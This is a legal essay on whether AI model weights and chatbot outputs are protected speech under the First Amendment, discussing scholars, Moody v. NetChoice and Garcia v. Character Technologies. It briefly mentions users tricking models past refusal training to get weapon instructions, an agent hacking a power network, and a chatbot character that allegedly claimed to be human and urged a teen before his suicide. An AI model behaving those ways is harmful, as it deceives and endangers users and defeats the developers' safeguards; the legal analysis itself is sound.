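Salib and colleagues argue that weights will almost never be any human's expression because no human writes them. Other scholars think this overlooks the many decisions people make when developing a model. Vanderbilt Law School's *Determining Free Speech Rules for AI Algorithms* summarizes work that calls AI algorithms "the agent(s) of human expression" because their makers embed choices and values at every stage. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, begins with *Moody*, in which the Supreme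 Court applied its protection for editorial judgment to social media companies that moderate content. A developer could build on that by comparing itself to an anthology editor, who chooses which texts to include.

Model weights differ from an anthology because an anthology's readers can see which poems the editor picked, while someone who opens a weights file sees decimals. Human choices also go into every manufactured product, including car brakes, without making it speech. The argument that a model embeds its developer's choices is more useful for the model's answers, where the developer's values may be visible.

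### Can anyone read weights yet?

Salib and colleagues claimed that nobody can read weights, and they cited the state of research in mid-2024 as support. Leading experts had just spent months and a great deal of computing power beginning to unpack the inner workings of one medium-sized model. This is the part of their argument most likely to go out of date. *Interpretability*, the field that tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their answers, has made progress since.

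In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found that it internally represented "Texas" on the way to answering "Austin". When they replaced that representation with the one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That September, Mark and Scher still thought the field largely did not understand how models work inside.

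The Anthropic researchers got their result by running the model and measuring what happened inside it, not by reading a file of numbers. Their method is consistent with Rozenshtein's 2024 claim that nobody can understand a model without running it or using sophisticated computational analysis.

If interpretability tools could turn any weights file into a clear English account of what the network computes, that account would be speech, and so would a paper discussing it. There would still be no author who had put a message in the file itself, but one legal argument for protecting the file would become stronger. *Corley* protected object code because a skilled programmer can learn something from it, and with good enough tools a developer could say the same of weights. If engineers had started sending each other weights to illustrate ideas, the developer could also show that to a judge in the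 Third Circuit. Better tools alone would not satisfy Krause, who asked how people use the code as well as what an expert could extract from it.

### Weights as information

The information argument avoids the problem of authorship. It relies on the line in *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, also used by the gun company, that describes creating and disseminating information as speech. In that case, Vermont had barred pharmacies from selling their prescription records for use in drug marketing, and nobody had composed those records as a message. A developer can argue that if publishing them is speech, so is publishing a numerical record of what training extracted from an enormous body of text.

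A person who publishes model weights could be the speaker even if someone or something else produced the numbers. *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) concerned an illegally intercepted phone call between two union leaders. The Supreme Court compared delivering a recording of the call to delivering a handbill or pamphlet, and treated a law against disclosing the call's contents as a regulation of pure speech.

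It also matters little to this argument that people can't read weights directly. A compressed copy of a novel is unreadable until software unpacks it, and it is hard to imagine a court letting a state ban the file for that reason. Some weights may contain texts similarly. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a copyright article, argues that a work can be "fixed" in weights if someone can reliably perceive or reproduce it from them, even though the stored version looks nothing like the original.

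Rozenshtein concedes that weights are in a sense a highly compressed version of the training data, and that the raw output of a seismograph or a DNA sequencer is presumably just as unilluminating to read as weights are. But he argues that people mainly use weights to instruct a computer, not to describe some underlying reality.

This is less convincing than his comparison with source code, because machines can use plenty of scientific data too. A DNA sequence describes part of an organism, but a laboratory can also feed it to a synthesizer that builds the molecule. If data lost First Amendment protection because machines can use it, a state could stop a biologist from publishing the sequence with little justification.

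A better answer depends on why people hand the information over, which Krause considered when she rejected the gun company's reliance on *Bartnicki* and *Sorrell*. People received the recording in *Bartnicki* so that they could learn what the union leaders had said. Someone who downloads weights usually wants to run the model, not to learn what the numbers are or recover the texts it was trained on. Weights also differ from a compressed novel, which gives every reader the same text, because a model produces answers to questions that its developer never saw.

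*Sorrell* is an uncertain precedent. Krause noted that the justices saw "a strong argument" that the pharmacy records were speech but did not decide the point. Vermont's law also targeted messages the state disliked, while a law against publishing weights that can help someone build a biological weapon does not. If legislators banned a model's weights because its answers favored one political party, *Sorrell* would be a much better precedent for the developer.

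A developer might also borrow from the gun company's complaint, which said that its files "do not self-execute" and are "mere information stores". That describes weights at least as well, since they do nothing until other software loads them. But Krause quoted those words and dismissed the complaint anyway. The description also sits awkwardly with the code argument, because calling weights inert data makes them seem less like the programs in *Bernstein* and *Junger*.

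Federal export rules exempt software that is already widely disseminated. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog links this exemption to First Amendment values of free access to information. But regulators can respect a value without being constitutionally required to, so the exemption doesn't establish that weights are speech.

### Weights as tools for speech and research

People can have a First Amendment interest in a tool that isn't itself speech. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. Salib and colleagues accept that the First Amendment protects tools for expression to some degree, but they say it protects them less strongly than it protects speech itself.

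Chilson and Whitehair say that developers, end users, websites such as GitHub that host open projects, and companies that rent out computing power to run models all have an interest in open weights. For example, their employer, the Abundance Institute, was building tools with Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, because a cheap model let the small nonprofit run more experiments for each donated dollar. The institute also did not want to depend on an AI company that might dislike its policy positions. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter, makes the economic case that universities, startups, and others can inspect and modify an open model and build on it without training one from scratch.

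Rozenshtein takes the access argument more seriously than the others. He writes that a government could not ban the sale of a video game, even though the machine-readable file that players buy is not itself protected. If people have a right to use AI models, a ban on distributing weights could violate it in the same way. But most people use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude over the internet, so they don't need the weights.

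A service that returns answers is enough for someone who wants help with an essay, but it doesn't give access to the network itself, which a researcher needs to study how the model works inside. It also doesn't let a journalist question a model without a company seeing the questions.

Online access can disappear, too. In June 2026, export controls barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic complied by shutting the models down altogether. If the weights had been public, people with copies could have kept running them.

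The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the digital rights group that had represented Bernstein, responded to those controls under the heading "Decades Later, Code Is Still Speech". It argued that freedom of expression requires access to tools like AI models, and that restricting this access raises the same concerns as the old restrictions on encryption. The comparison is loose, because Bernstein wanted to publish something he had written, while Anthropic had not published its weights and the order kept people from using a service. EFF's argument is about users' need for a tool, and it doesn't depend on code being speech. EFF also accepted that real cybersecurity risks may eventually justify limited regulation. Much of its objection was that the government had singled out one company without clear and fair standards.

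The access argument is strongest against a broad ban. If a law covered only a few exceptionally dangerous models, people could use the many others to write, make pictures and do most kinds of research. Scientists who study the dangerous models would have no substitute, but legislators could let qualified laboratories obtain the weights. A developer who wanted to post the weights publicly would then have a harder time relying on the scientists' interests.

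### Publishing weights as a protest

Actions can be speech if they carry a message. In 1970, a student in Seattle hung an American flag upside down from his window with a peace symbol taped to it. In *Spence v. Washington* (1974), the Supreme Court reversed his conviction. Under the two-part test from that case, an action is speech if the person intended to convey a particular message and viewers were very likely to understand it. Salib and colleagues conclude that weights fail both parts, because nobody designs the numbers to convey a particular message and nobody who looked at them would understand one.

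Expression that fails the *Spence* test can still be protected. As Blackman and Flores point out in the gun petition, the Supreme Court held in *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian & Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), a parade case, that protected expression need not have a narrow, articulable message. An abstract painting, for example, is protected without one. The *Spence* test is therefore more useful for showing that some conduct is expressive than for proving that an unfamiliar medium is not.

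Posting weights can also be a protest, whether or not the numbers mean anything. Suppose a state bans the distribution of certain weights, and a programmer posts them with a manifesto against the ban on the day it takes effect. The audience would understand the protest without opening the file. Rozenshtein accepts that the First Amendment would apply here, though he expects such cases to be rare. He adds that the government would still win if its ban passed intermediate scrutiny. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968) to uphold a conviction for burning a draft card.

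A court might not even accept that posting the weights was expressive. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools had restricted military recruiters' access to their campuses to show disapproval of the military's policy on gay service members. The Supreme Court held that this was not inherently expressive, because an observer would need an explanation to see the message. Posting weights looks the same whether the programmer is protesting or just sharing a model, so most of the message would come from the manifesto. The state could enforce its ban on the file while leaving the manifesto online.

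The blogger Alec Muffett responded to Rozenshtein's essay by predicting that people would be printing weights on T-shirts by 2026. Opponents of the 1990s encryption rules had worn shirts with code on them. Rozenshtein's toy network would easily fit on a shirt, but a model that small is unlikely to concern safety regulators. The largest version of Llama 3.1 would fill 405 million pages at a thousand numbers per page.

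### One release under the Third Circuit's test

Suppose a company in New Jersey releases a large language model's weights, its Python training code, and a paper explaining how the company built the model. The state then bans distributing any of these for models that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, and the company sues.

The paper is the easiest part. It consists of prose and equations for people to read, so a judge would not need a special test for code. For the other two parts, the judge would turn to Krause's five considerations.

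| Consideration | Weights | Training code |
|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | Billions of numbers; not source code, and not quite object code either | Source code, probably with comments for other engineers |
| Use in context | Software loads them to run the model; some people alter the model or study it | Engineers read it, adapt it and run it |
| Who communicates with whom | Mainly a file supplying a machine | Programmers with each other, and with a machine |
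| Purpose | To compute answers | To train a model and to show how it was done |
| What it communicates | Nothing that a reader could state from the numbers | The method, step by step |

The training code should easily qualify as speech. Mark and Scher reach the same conclusion from the older cases. They argue that people write, analyze and refine the algorithms for training and running a model, and that graduate courses teach similar techniques, while nobody discusses a model's individual weights. They caution that a company's algorithms may raise different concerns from Bernstein's, which he developed and discussed as an academic.

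Mark and Scher also compare a model to a skyscraper, whose structural plans are functional and whose architectural plans are expressive. That division is doubtful, because engineers also communicate through structural plans. The analogy would work better if the paper and the training code were the plans and the weights were the building. They anticipate the objection that a language model's function, unlike an elevator shaft's, is itself expressive. But a printing press also exists to produce language, and that doesn't make the press speech. The objection is stronger if the model's answers are someone's speech, which is a separate question.

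The company could strengthen its argument that the weights are speech by pleading facts, as CTRLPEW did for its gun files. It could name the universities that had downloaded the weights, cite the resulting papers, and say that it released the weights partly so that other scientists could examine them. It could also include *checkpoints*, copies of the weights saved at different stages of training, which are useful for studying how a model learns. All this would help with use, participants and purpose. On the remaining consideration, the company would still have to explain what the weights communicate beyond the sort of thing that people can learn about Kerr's padlock by examining it.

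Such a complaint might survive a motion to dismiss, since Krause left open how many of her considerations a publisher must satisfy. The company's chances would be best if it were sending the weights to a few named laboratories. A public download link is harder to defend, because most people who click it probably want to run the model, and Krause's test concerns the particular use that the law burdens. Moving the case to Ohio would help the company with its training code, which *Junger* covers automatically as source code, but would not do the same for the weights.

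The company's decision to publish all three parts would also help the state in one respect. Chilson and Whitehair explain that sharing weights spares other people the high cost of the data and computing power needed to train a model. Because the paper and the code already explain the method, much of what the weights add is that saving. If the state had banned only the weights, it could plausibly argue that it was restricting a capability and not ideas. It can't argue that about a ban on the paper, and Mark and Scher expect courts to presume that a government order against publishing AI research is unconstitutional.

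## Whose speech, if anyone's, is a model's output?

Most of a chatbot's answers are ordinary sentences that people can read, so they avoid the main problem with calling weights speech, but they have no obvious speaker. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord may keep her deposit, and the chatbot explains the law in her state. Nobody at the company that built the chatbot had considered her question, and she did not know the answer.

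Few people on either side think a state could censor such answers freely. Even Salib and colleagues, who reject the outputs theory, agree that courts would rightly strike down a law that stopped AI systems from criticizing the government. The dispute is over whose rights such a law would violate. The answer matters for safety laws because a developer's right to expression protects different things from a user's right to speak or receive information, and courts may not protect these rights equally.

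### The developer as speaker

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, compare an AI company to a newspaper publisher. The publisher hires reporters and gives them rules to get reliable coverage of current events, just as the company picks training data and uses human ratings to get reliable replies to users' questions. On this view, it shouldn't matter that the company works through algorithms and the publisher through employees.

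Volokh and colleagues aren't sure the comparison holds. Hiring, firing and other business decisions also influence what a corporation says, and presumably the First Amendment doesn't protect all of them. Also, a newspaper's staff write its articles, while nobody at an AI company has seen most of its chatbot's answers. Volokh and colleagues call the question hard, but suggest courts may never need to answer it because users have First Amendment rights of their own.

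Salib thinks a model's output is nobody's speech. He contrasts chatbots with video games, which the Supreme Court has treated as their makers' speech. In *Papers, Please*, the player checks passports at the border of a totalitarian state. The game's designer can leave some encounters to chance, but has to make sure they fit the theme. If the game praised the regime as often as it condemned it, nobody would think the designer was condemning totalitarianism.

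The developers of general-purpose models want a system that can discuss anything, not one that conveys a consistent message. ChatGPT can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, about which OpenAI's engineers presumably know nothing. When Salib asked Anthropic's Claude for its favorite Beatle, it answered Paul McCartney, which would not be a malfunction even if everyone at Anthropic preferred George Harrison. Salib compares a model that happens to give an answer its developer agrees with to a stopped watch, which doesn't tell the time even when it is right. His argument gets stronger as models improve, because they can give more answers that their developers don't know and so could not have had in mind.

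Older scholarship offered developers more support. In 2013 the law professor Stuart Minor Benjamin argued that search results communicate their programmers' judgment about which websites are worth reading. But he acknowledged that an algorithm might stop reflecting human decisions in this way, and Salib thinks generative AI has reached that point. He also doesn't think it helps developers that most of them are corporations, because a corporation has free speech rights so that people don't lose theirs by working through one. OpenAI therefore can't claim an answer as speech if no person there could.

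### What *Moody* added

Salib wrote before the Supreme Court decided *Moody v. NetChoice* in July 2024, and that decision is now the best precedent for developers. Florida and Texas had limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not properly assessed the facial challenges. But a majority also explained how the First Amendment applies to a feed. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that platforms make "expressive choices" when they use their own guidelines to decide which posts to display and in what order, even though other people wrote the posts. She suggested that direct messages might be different, because passing them on involves less editorial choice.

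In *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Brown (2026) reasons that if a platform expresses itself by banning certain posts, a company arguably does the same by preventing its chatbot from producing certain text. But Brown cautions that users may not see any message in a rule that stops a conversation from becoming too sexual.

Writing for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) goes further in *AI + 1A*, arguing that companies make editorial choices when they select training data, set training goals and decide what a model should refuse. He concedes that *Moody*'s explanation of feeds was not strictly necessary to the ruling, but the Court gave it to guide the lower courts. He answers Salib's point about breadth with *Hurley*, in which the Supreme Court protected the right of a Boston parade's organizers to exclude a gay and lesbian group, though they let almost anyone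 else march. Barthold argues that the organizers would have had the same protection if they had admitted everyone, so a company doesn't lose its rights by letting a chatbot talk about almost anything.

This is a good reply to the claim that breadth alone defeats protection, but a parade isn't much like a chatbot. Each group of marchers brings a message, and the organizers combine the groups into something that spectators watch as a whole. Nobody watches a chatbot's private conversations as a whole. *Moody* therefore fits a developer's policy on what to refuse much better than it fits the answers themselves. If a state ordered a chatbot to argue for a position that its developer had trained it to avoid, the developer could argue much as the platforms did.

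Four of the nine justices also raised doubts about AI, which the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) has collected, but none resolved them. In her separate opinion, Justice Barrett accepted that an algorithm may simply carry out its owners' expressive choice, but she was less sure about one that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She also asked whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners have an AI tool remove "hateful" content and leave it to a large language model to determine what is hateful. Justices Alito, Thomas and Gorsuch pointed out that even programmers don't really understand why their models make the decisions they do, and asked whether such decisions are "equally expressive as the decisions made by humans".

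A chatbot is a harder case for the developer than Barrett's example, in which the model only sorts posts that people wrote. One trial judge has cited her concurrence in doubting that a chatbot's words were speech. Barthold considers the whole inquiry a mistake. He points out that Jackson Pollock did not know exactly where his paint would land, and that no librarian knows every view in a large collection, yet the First Amendment protects both paintings and libraries. But Pollock could look at a canvas before he exhibited it, and people wrote the library's books. A chatbot's answer usually reaches the user before anyone at the company sees it.

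### How much control does training give a developer?

Both sides treat control over a model's output as important. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, argue that virtually none of a general-purpose model's output is protected speech, but accept that protection becomes more likely the more closely a developer directs the model. Volokh and colleagues say that people may speak through a model if they have carefully shaped its answers to reflect their personal views. A church, for example, could fine-tune a small model to answer questions about its doctrine and refuse all others. Those answers would look much more like the church's speech than an OpenAI model's advice about a deposit looks like OpenAI's.

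Large developers steer their models too. Paradis notes that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give starkly different results from one trained on MSNBC. Barthold cites OpenAI's statement that it uses every stage of training to instill its "principles, policies and human values". He also cites the new constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026. This document sets out how the models should respond, and Anthropic uses it in training.

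The constitution is plainly Anthropic's speech, but it doesn't follow that the trained model's answers are. Salib imagines a mother who teaches her child to be kind, and the child then says, "I love Aunt Jennifer." The mother hasn't expressed love for Aunt Jennifer, whom she may dislike. Similarly, if a developer instilled Buddhist values in a model, most of its answers about the weather or the history of the Yucatán would still convey nothing the developer had thought about.

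The comparison with a child works better for some answers than for others. When a model refuses to help with hacking because its developer trained it to refuse, the refusal carries out the developer's decision about as directly as removing a post carries out a platform's. For the question about the tenant's deposit, the developer may have decided only that the answer should be accurate and polite, since even very detailed written principles may not cover landlords.

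A company can shape a model's output without meaning what the output appears to express. In early 2024, Google's Gemini image generator produced Asian Vikings and Black Nazis. According to Paradis, Google seems to have been rewriting users' requests behind the scenes to make the pictures more diverse. Barthold argues that the public was outraged because people understood that Google controlled the pictures, and that Google soon changed them. Both points are fair, but Google had presumably not set out to tell anyone that Vikings were Asian.

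The same gap is a problem for a developer that wants to challenge a safety law. AI companies don't want their models to help people build illegal weapons, as Barthold himself notes, and they train them to refuse. But users can get around this training, and Salib and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no known method reliably prevented it. If a user tricks a model into explaining how to make a nerve agent, the developer can hardly call the explanation its own message, since it tried to prevent it. A developer that left out such safeguards because it believed all information should be free would have a more coherent claim. Better control over models would help developers argue that ordinary answers are their speech, but it would also make a ban on dangerous answers easier to obey.

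### The user as speaker

Cass Sunstein's alternative is that the model is the user's instrument, so banning its output restricts the person who typed the prompt. Salib disagrees, using an example in which Amber asks her friend Betty for a poem about fettuccine Alfredo. Betty's haiku mentions cream, which the traditional recipe doesn't contain, and Salib attributes the mistake to Betty because the words are hers. GPT-4 actually wrote the haiku at Salib's request. Brown reports a similar argument by the philosopher Fisher, who thinks users leave too many detailed decisions to the model to be sole authors of its text.

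A model's output becomes the user's speech when the user adopts it. If Amber chants the haiku in the street, the chant is her speech, and so is a chatbot's political slogan once a user posts it. Salib therefore distinguishes between stopping a model from generating text and stopping a person from publishing it, and he says safety laws would only stop the model. He argues that even when a user asks a model to fill in a missing section of a research paper, the new section isn't the user's speech until the user accepts it.

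Volokh and colleagues answer this well by comparison with filming police officers in public, which several federal appeals courts have recognized as a right. Someone who presses the record button isn't yet saying anything, but the film may become part of what that person says later. A state could not defend a ban on filming the police by promising that people may publish any film they make. By the same reasoning, a right to publish a chatbot's slogan is worth less if the state has banned using a chatbot to write one. Volokh and colleagues add that "the press" in the First Amendment refers to a technology, the printing press.

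The analogy has limits, because a camera records what its user points it at, and the filming cases concerned public officials. Salib also accepts that models are useful tools for speech. He mentions proofreading, brainstorming and a performance artist who spends a month speaking only the words a model sends to her earpiece. He disagrees with Volokh and colleagues about how much protection a tool deserves. They want full protection, as for the internet, while he wants the weaker protection courts give to loudspeakers. Either way, a user has a much better claim against a law that stops chatbots from helping with political speeches than against one that blocks working recipes for nerve agents, because very few people need such a recipe to say what they want to say.

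### The model as speaker

If neither the developer nor the user is speaking, perhaps the model is. Massaro and Norton argued for this possibility in 2016, partly on the grounds that corporations have free speech rights although they aren't human. But corporations hold those rights on behalf of people, as Massaro and Norton agree, so they are a poor precedent for giving a machine rights of its own.

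Philosophers disagree about whether a model can speak in the relevant sense. The law professor Tim Wu argued in 2013 that speaking machines help people communicate but can't identify with the information they handle. Garvey replied that people also say plenty of things without reflecting on them. Brown thinks people differ from models because they can endorse or reject what they have said, even if they don't always do so, and doubts that models can. Brown also reports an argument by Butlin and Viebahn that only speakers whom others can sanction can make assertions. On this view, people don't sanction an unreliable chatbot when they stop trusting it, because losing their trust is no worse for the chatbot than for a broken thermometer.

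Courts can reject the model's claim without settling any of this. Foreigners abroad can speak but have no First Amendment rights, and neither do animals. In 1983 a federal appeals court refused to hear a free speech claim on behalf of Blackie, a talking cat, because he was not a "person" under the Bill of Rights. Salib suspects that a model's outputs may be its own expression, so he objects to its claim on legal grounds. He adds that granting models rights would raise questions that earlier extensions of rights did not, such as whether an identical copy of a model that lost a free speech case may sue again.

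### The user as listener

Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, calls the search for a human speaker a "misguided side quest". Lyons, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, points out that the First Amendment protects anonymous, fictional and corporate speech, as well as video games, even though the player helps determine what happens in them. These examples don't prove that speech can exist without a speaker. Somebody wrote the anonymous pamphlet, even if readers don't know who, and somebody designed the game. Lyons's argument about the audience is stronger. When the government blocks an answer, a patient asking about a diagnosis or a tenant asking about her rights loses information, whatever its source.

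Volokh and colleagues also think this is the strongest argument for protecting outputs. They note that courts have said the dead have no constitutional rights, but Americans surely have a right to read Aristotle and Machiavelli. Their best precedent is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A federal law let the Post Office hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Supreme Court struck down the law because it restricted the addressee's rights, even though the sender was a foreign government.

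Barthold adds *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Court overturned a bookseller's conviction for having an obscene book in his shop. If he had to answer for the contents of every book, he would stock fewer, and the public would lose access to lawful books too. The case is useful against a vague safety law because an AI company that faces heavy penalties for a few dangerous answers may block many harmless ones.

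Some opponents reply that a right to listen requires speech to listen to. *Intentionally Unintentional* argues that models have no intention to communicate, so their outputs aren't speech and users have little or no right to receive them. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls the listener argument perhaps the most compelling one, but compares a model's output to the crash of a falling tree, which doesn't become speech because someone hears it. The comparison is poor because a chatbot's explanation of the law gives a tenant the same information as a leaflet with the same words. The position in *Intentionally Unintentional* would also leave users with little basis for challenging a law that stopped chatbots from criticizing the government.

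Still, being informative can't be enough to make something speech. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, argues that the First Amendment covers AI-generated posts, images and reviews, partly because they contribute to democratic debate and because people have an interest in receiving them. But Mei excludes car alarms and GPS directions, which don't convey ideas. A GPS device tells a driver something useful, and so does a chatbot that explains how to reset a router. Many chatbot answers fall between GPS directions and a political argument, and supporters of listeners' rights have not clearly explained where to draw the line.

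Salib accepts that users have rights as listeners, but argues that these are weak when the speaker has none. He relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). Stanford had invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, to speak, and the government refused him a visa under a law against advocates of world communism. The Supreme Court recognized that American professors had an interest in hearing him, but the government won because it had a legitimate reason for its decision. In *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), the Court upheld a California rule that barred journalists from interviewing prisoners of their choice face to face. The state adopted the rule because some prisoners had gained influence from the publicity and caused trouble in prison. Salib argues that if politicians can restrict listening for reasons like these, they can certainly restrict it to prevent mass killing.

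Sunstein objects that *Mandel* is a special case about immigration. Salib answers with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), in which the Court protected a foreign union organizer from deportation over communist publications. The organizer was already in the United States, so he had free speech rights of his own. The case supports Salib's distinction between speakers and listeners, but it doesn't show that listeners' rights are equally weak everywhere. Judges usually defer to officials on immigration and prisons. *Mandel* and the prison ruling also both concerned meetings in person. Americans could still read Mandel, and the Court held in another case that prisoners could send uncensored letters.

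A ban on an answer is closer to the withheld mail in *Lamont*, because it keeps the words themselves from the reader. Salib reads *Lamont* mainly as a privacy case, since the law forced people to identify themselves as readers of communist literature, but the Court also relied directly on the addressee's rights. Listeners therefore probably have more protection than Salib allows. It is less clear how much this helps someone who wants instructions for making a weapon, since *Lamont* was about political reading.

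### Outputs that do things

The tenant reads her answer and decides what to do, but some outputs have effects without anyone reading them. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in steps, perhaps by running programs, moving files or buying things online. If an agent breaks into a power company's network, the text it sends to the company's computers is a series of commands that convey nothing to any person. In *Corley*, the DVD case, the court upheld a restriction on a program because of what it could make a computer do. It makes no difference that the same model could have used similar text to explain hacking to a student.

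An agent's work can include both speech and actions that are not speech. Suppose someone asks an agent to organize a protest. It might email a club's members, pay for a hall and delete an old guest list. The email is text for people to read, and if the user approves it, it is clearly the user's speech. The payment and the deletion are not speech, although they serve a gathering that the First Amendment protects. A state could require safeguards against unauthorized payments without restricting the email's content.

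This distinction helps assess the argument that AI is a product. *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (2026) describes how the scholars Kaminski and Jones distinguish the legal view of AI as a speaker from the view of AI as a product, which comes from consumer protection law. Barthold replies that books and films are products too, and that regulating what a chatbot says is regulating speech, whatever a legislature calls it. He is right that calling a chatbot a product doesn't settle whether its advice is speech. The product label fits much better when an agent deletes the wrong files, because the owner is complaining about what the agent did, not about any idea it conveyed. Barthold accepts that a state can regulate an AI system's cybersecurity or ban its use for racial discrimination in hiring.

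Exploit code, which takes advantage of a security flaw, is a set of commands when an agent runs it. When a chatbot displays it instead, a security researcher may study it and a criminal may copy and run it. Lyons cites *Corley* for the idea that code is speech when a person can understand and assess it. That helps the researcher, but *Corley* protected programmers who were communicating with each other, and when a model writes the code, only the reader is a person.

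Whether a protein design is speech again depends on where the output goes. Salib and colleagues describe designing proteins as an "entirely non-expressive" use of AI, while Paradis assumes that models built for such work have the same protection as scientific data. A protein design is typically a sequence of letters that stand for chemical building blocks. A biologist who reads the sequence learns something and might publish it, which would be speech. If software sends the sequence straight to a machine that makes the molecule, nobody learns anything, and the output is closer to a command. Salib and colleagues' description is therefore much more convincing when the laboratory is automated than when a scientist reads the design.

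A chatbot's instructions for making a weapon are harder to classify than an agent's commands. They are written for people to read, and Lyons notes that courts have protected recipes and instruction manuals, but readers may value the weapon instructions mainly because they work. Paradis wants strict scrutiny for laws that target language models themselves. In 2024, however, he described questions about their outputs as "still mostly theoretical" and thought existing doctrine would support a ban on AI systems generating instructions for making illegal drugs, evading taxes or arranging a murder for hire.

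SB 1047's list of hazards included both help with making weapons, which a model might give in plain English, and damage that a model caused by acting on its own. A user could have claimed a right to read the first kind of output, but the theory that outputs are speech provides very little support for an objection to limits on the second.

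## What have courts said about AI output so far?

US courts have said very little about whether a chatbot's answers are speech. A federal judge in Florida considered the question in 2025 and left it open. Other judges may find the reasoning useful, but they don't have to follow it. In 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI challenged AI laws in Colorado and Minnesota on free speech grounds, but neither case has produced a ruling on whether AI output is speech.

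### *Garcia* and the right to hear a chatbot

Character.AI is an app for chatting with invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, downloaded it in April 2023, when it was rated for ages twelve and up. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones* and wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of them. His schoolwork and mental health declined. In February 2024 he took his own life, moments after the character asked him to come home to her.

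His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google, which had supplied computing services and later licensed the model. She argued that the app was defective, that the companies had been careless and had failed to warn her, and that the characters misled users by insisting they were real people. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the defendants asked Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the suit at the pleading stage, so she had to take Garcia's account as true in her ruling.

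The defendants mainly argued that the characters' words are speech, that users have a right to receive it, and that the First Amendment therefore bars every claim. Conway first decided that a company may rely on its users' rights, although people can usually assert only their own. The Supreme Court had let a beer seller challenge a law against selling beer to young men, and she thought Character Technologies was in a similar position. This part of the ruling helps developers, because Volokh and colleagues consider the listener's right the best basis for protecting outputs.

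The defendants still had to convince her that the output was speech. They compared the app's characters to characters in video games and to people on social media, both of which have received First Amendment protection. Conway replied that what matters is *how* a chatbot resembles a protected medium. The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through such things as characters, dialogue and plot. The defendants, she wrote, "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM is a large language model.)

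The two sides also disagreed about whether words need intent behind them to count as speech. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, Garcia argued that the characters are machines without sentience, so nobody had shown intent behind their words. The company answered that its characters produce "pure speech", which needs no such proof. Conway agreed that the intent requirement comes from the test for expressive conduct, such as displaying an altered flag. But she reasoned that if conduct has to be expressive to count as speech, speech must be expressive too.

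To decide whether the output was expressive, she asked, as Justice Barrett had in *Moody*, whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a language model makes the decision. She thought Character.AI was closer to that situation than to an algorithm that carries out its owner's decision. She was therefore "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", and her heading for that part of the ruling adds "at this stage".

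In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, Judge Conway declined to say that the output of the company's language models is speech, but the company could have raised the argument again once there was evidence. Courthouse News incorrectly reported that she had said the models "are not speech". The company also sought permission to appeal immediately, with support from FIRE, a free speech group.

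The case ended before the court decided whether AI output is speech. A January 7, 2026 court filing showed that Garcia had reached an agreement with all the defendants, who also settled four other cases, according to Duffy in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported.

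### How much *Garcia* helps a safety law

The law professor Eric Goldman criticized almost every part of the ruling. He argues that stringing words together is the definition of speech, and that the only real question is who the speaker is (Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*). That definition is too broad, since an AI agent can string together words that only another computer will ever process. But he is right that Conway relied heavily on Barrett's concurrence, which isn't binding law and in which Barrett only raised questions.

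Barrett's questions also didn't fit the defense well. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), a critique from the American Enterprise Institute, points out that the case was about users' right to receive speech, not a company's editorial rights. A reader can get ideas from a text whether or not its publisher chose them, so answering "no" to Barrett's question doesn't defeat the reader's claim. Character.AI also supplies characters and dialogue, two of the features that led the Supreme Court to protect video games. A fuller argument on these points might have persuaded Conway or an appeals court.

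Goldman suggests that the defendants emphasized listeners' rights to avoid saying whether they publish the chatbot's words, which could hurt them in other lawsuits. He thinks they gave up some of their best First Amendment arguments by doing so. They also had to defend a right to receive messages in a case where the listener had allegedly become addicted to the messages and harmed himself.

Conway's ruling on product liability may be more useful to legislators. Courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products. They have refused, for example, to hold the makers of games and films strictly liable for violence that their work allegedly inspired. Conway let Garcia's product claims proceed only so far as they arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia had complained that the app didn't confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems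 or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering.

Goldman calls this distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does, and because design is part of a developer's expression. His objection is stronger for the stuttering, which is part of how a character talks, than for a missing report button. He also argued that the First Amendment forbids the government to require age checks online, but he wrote before June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornographic websites.

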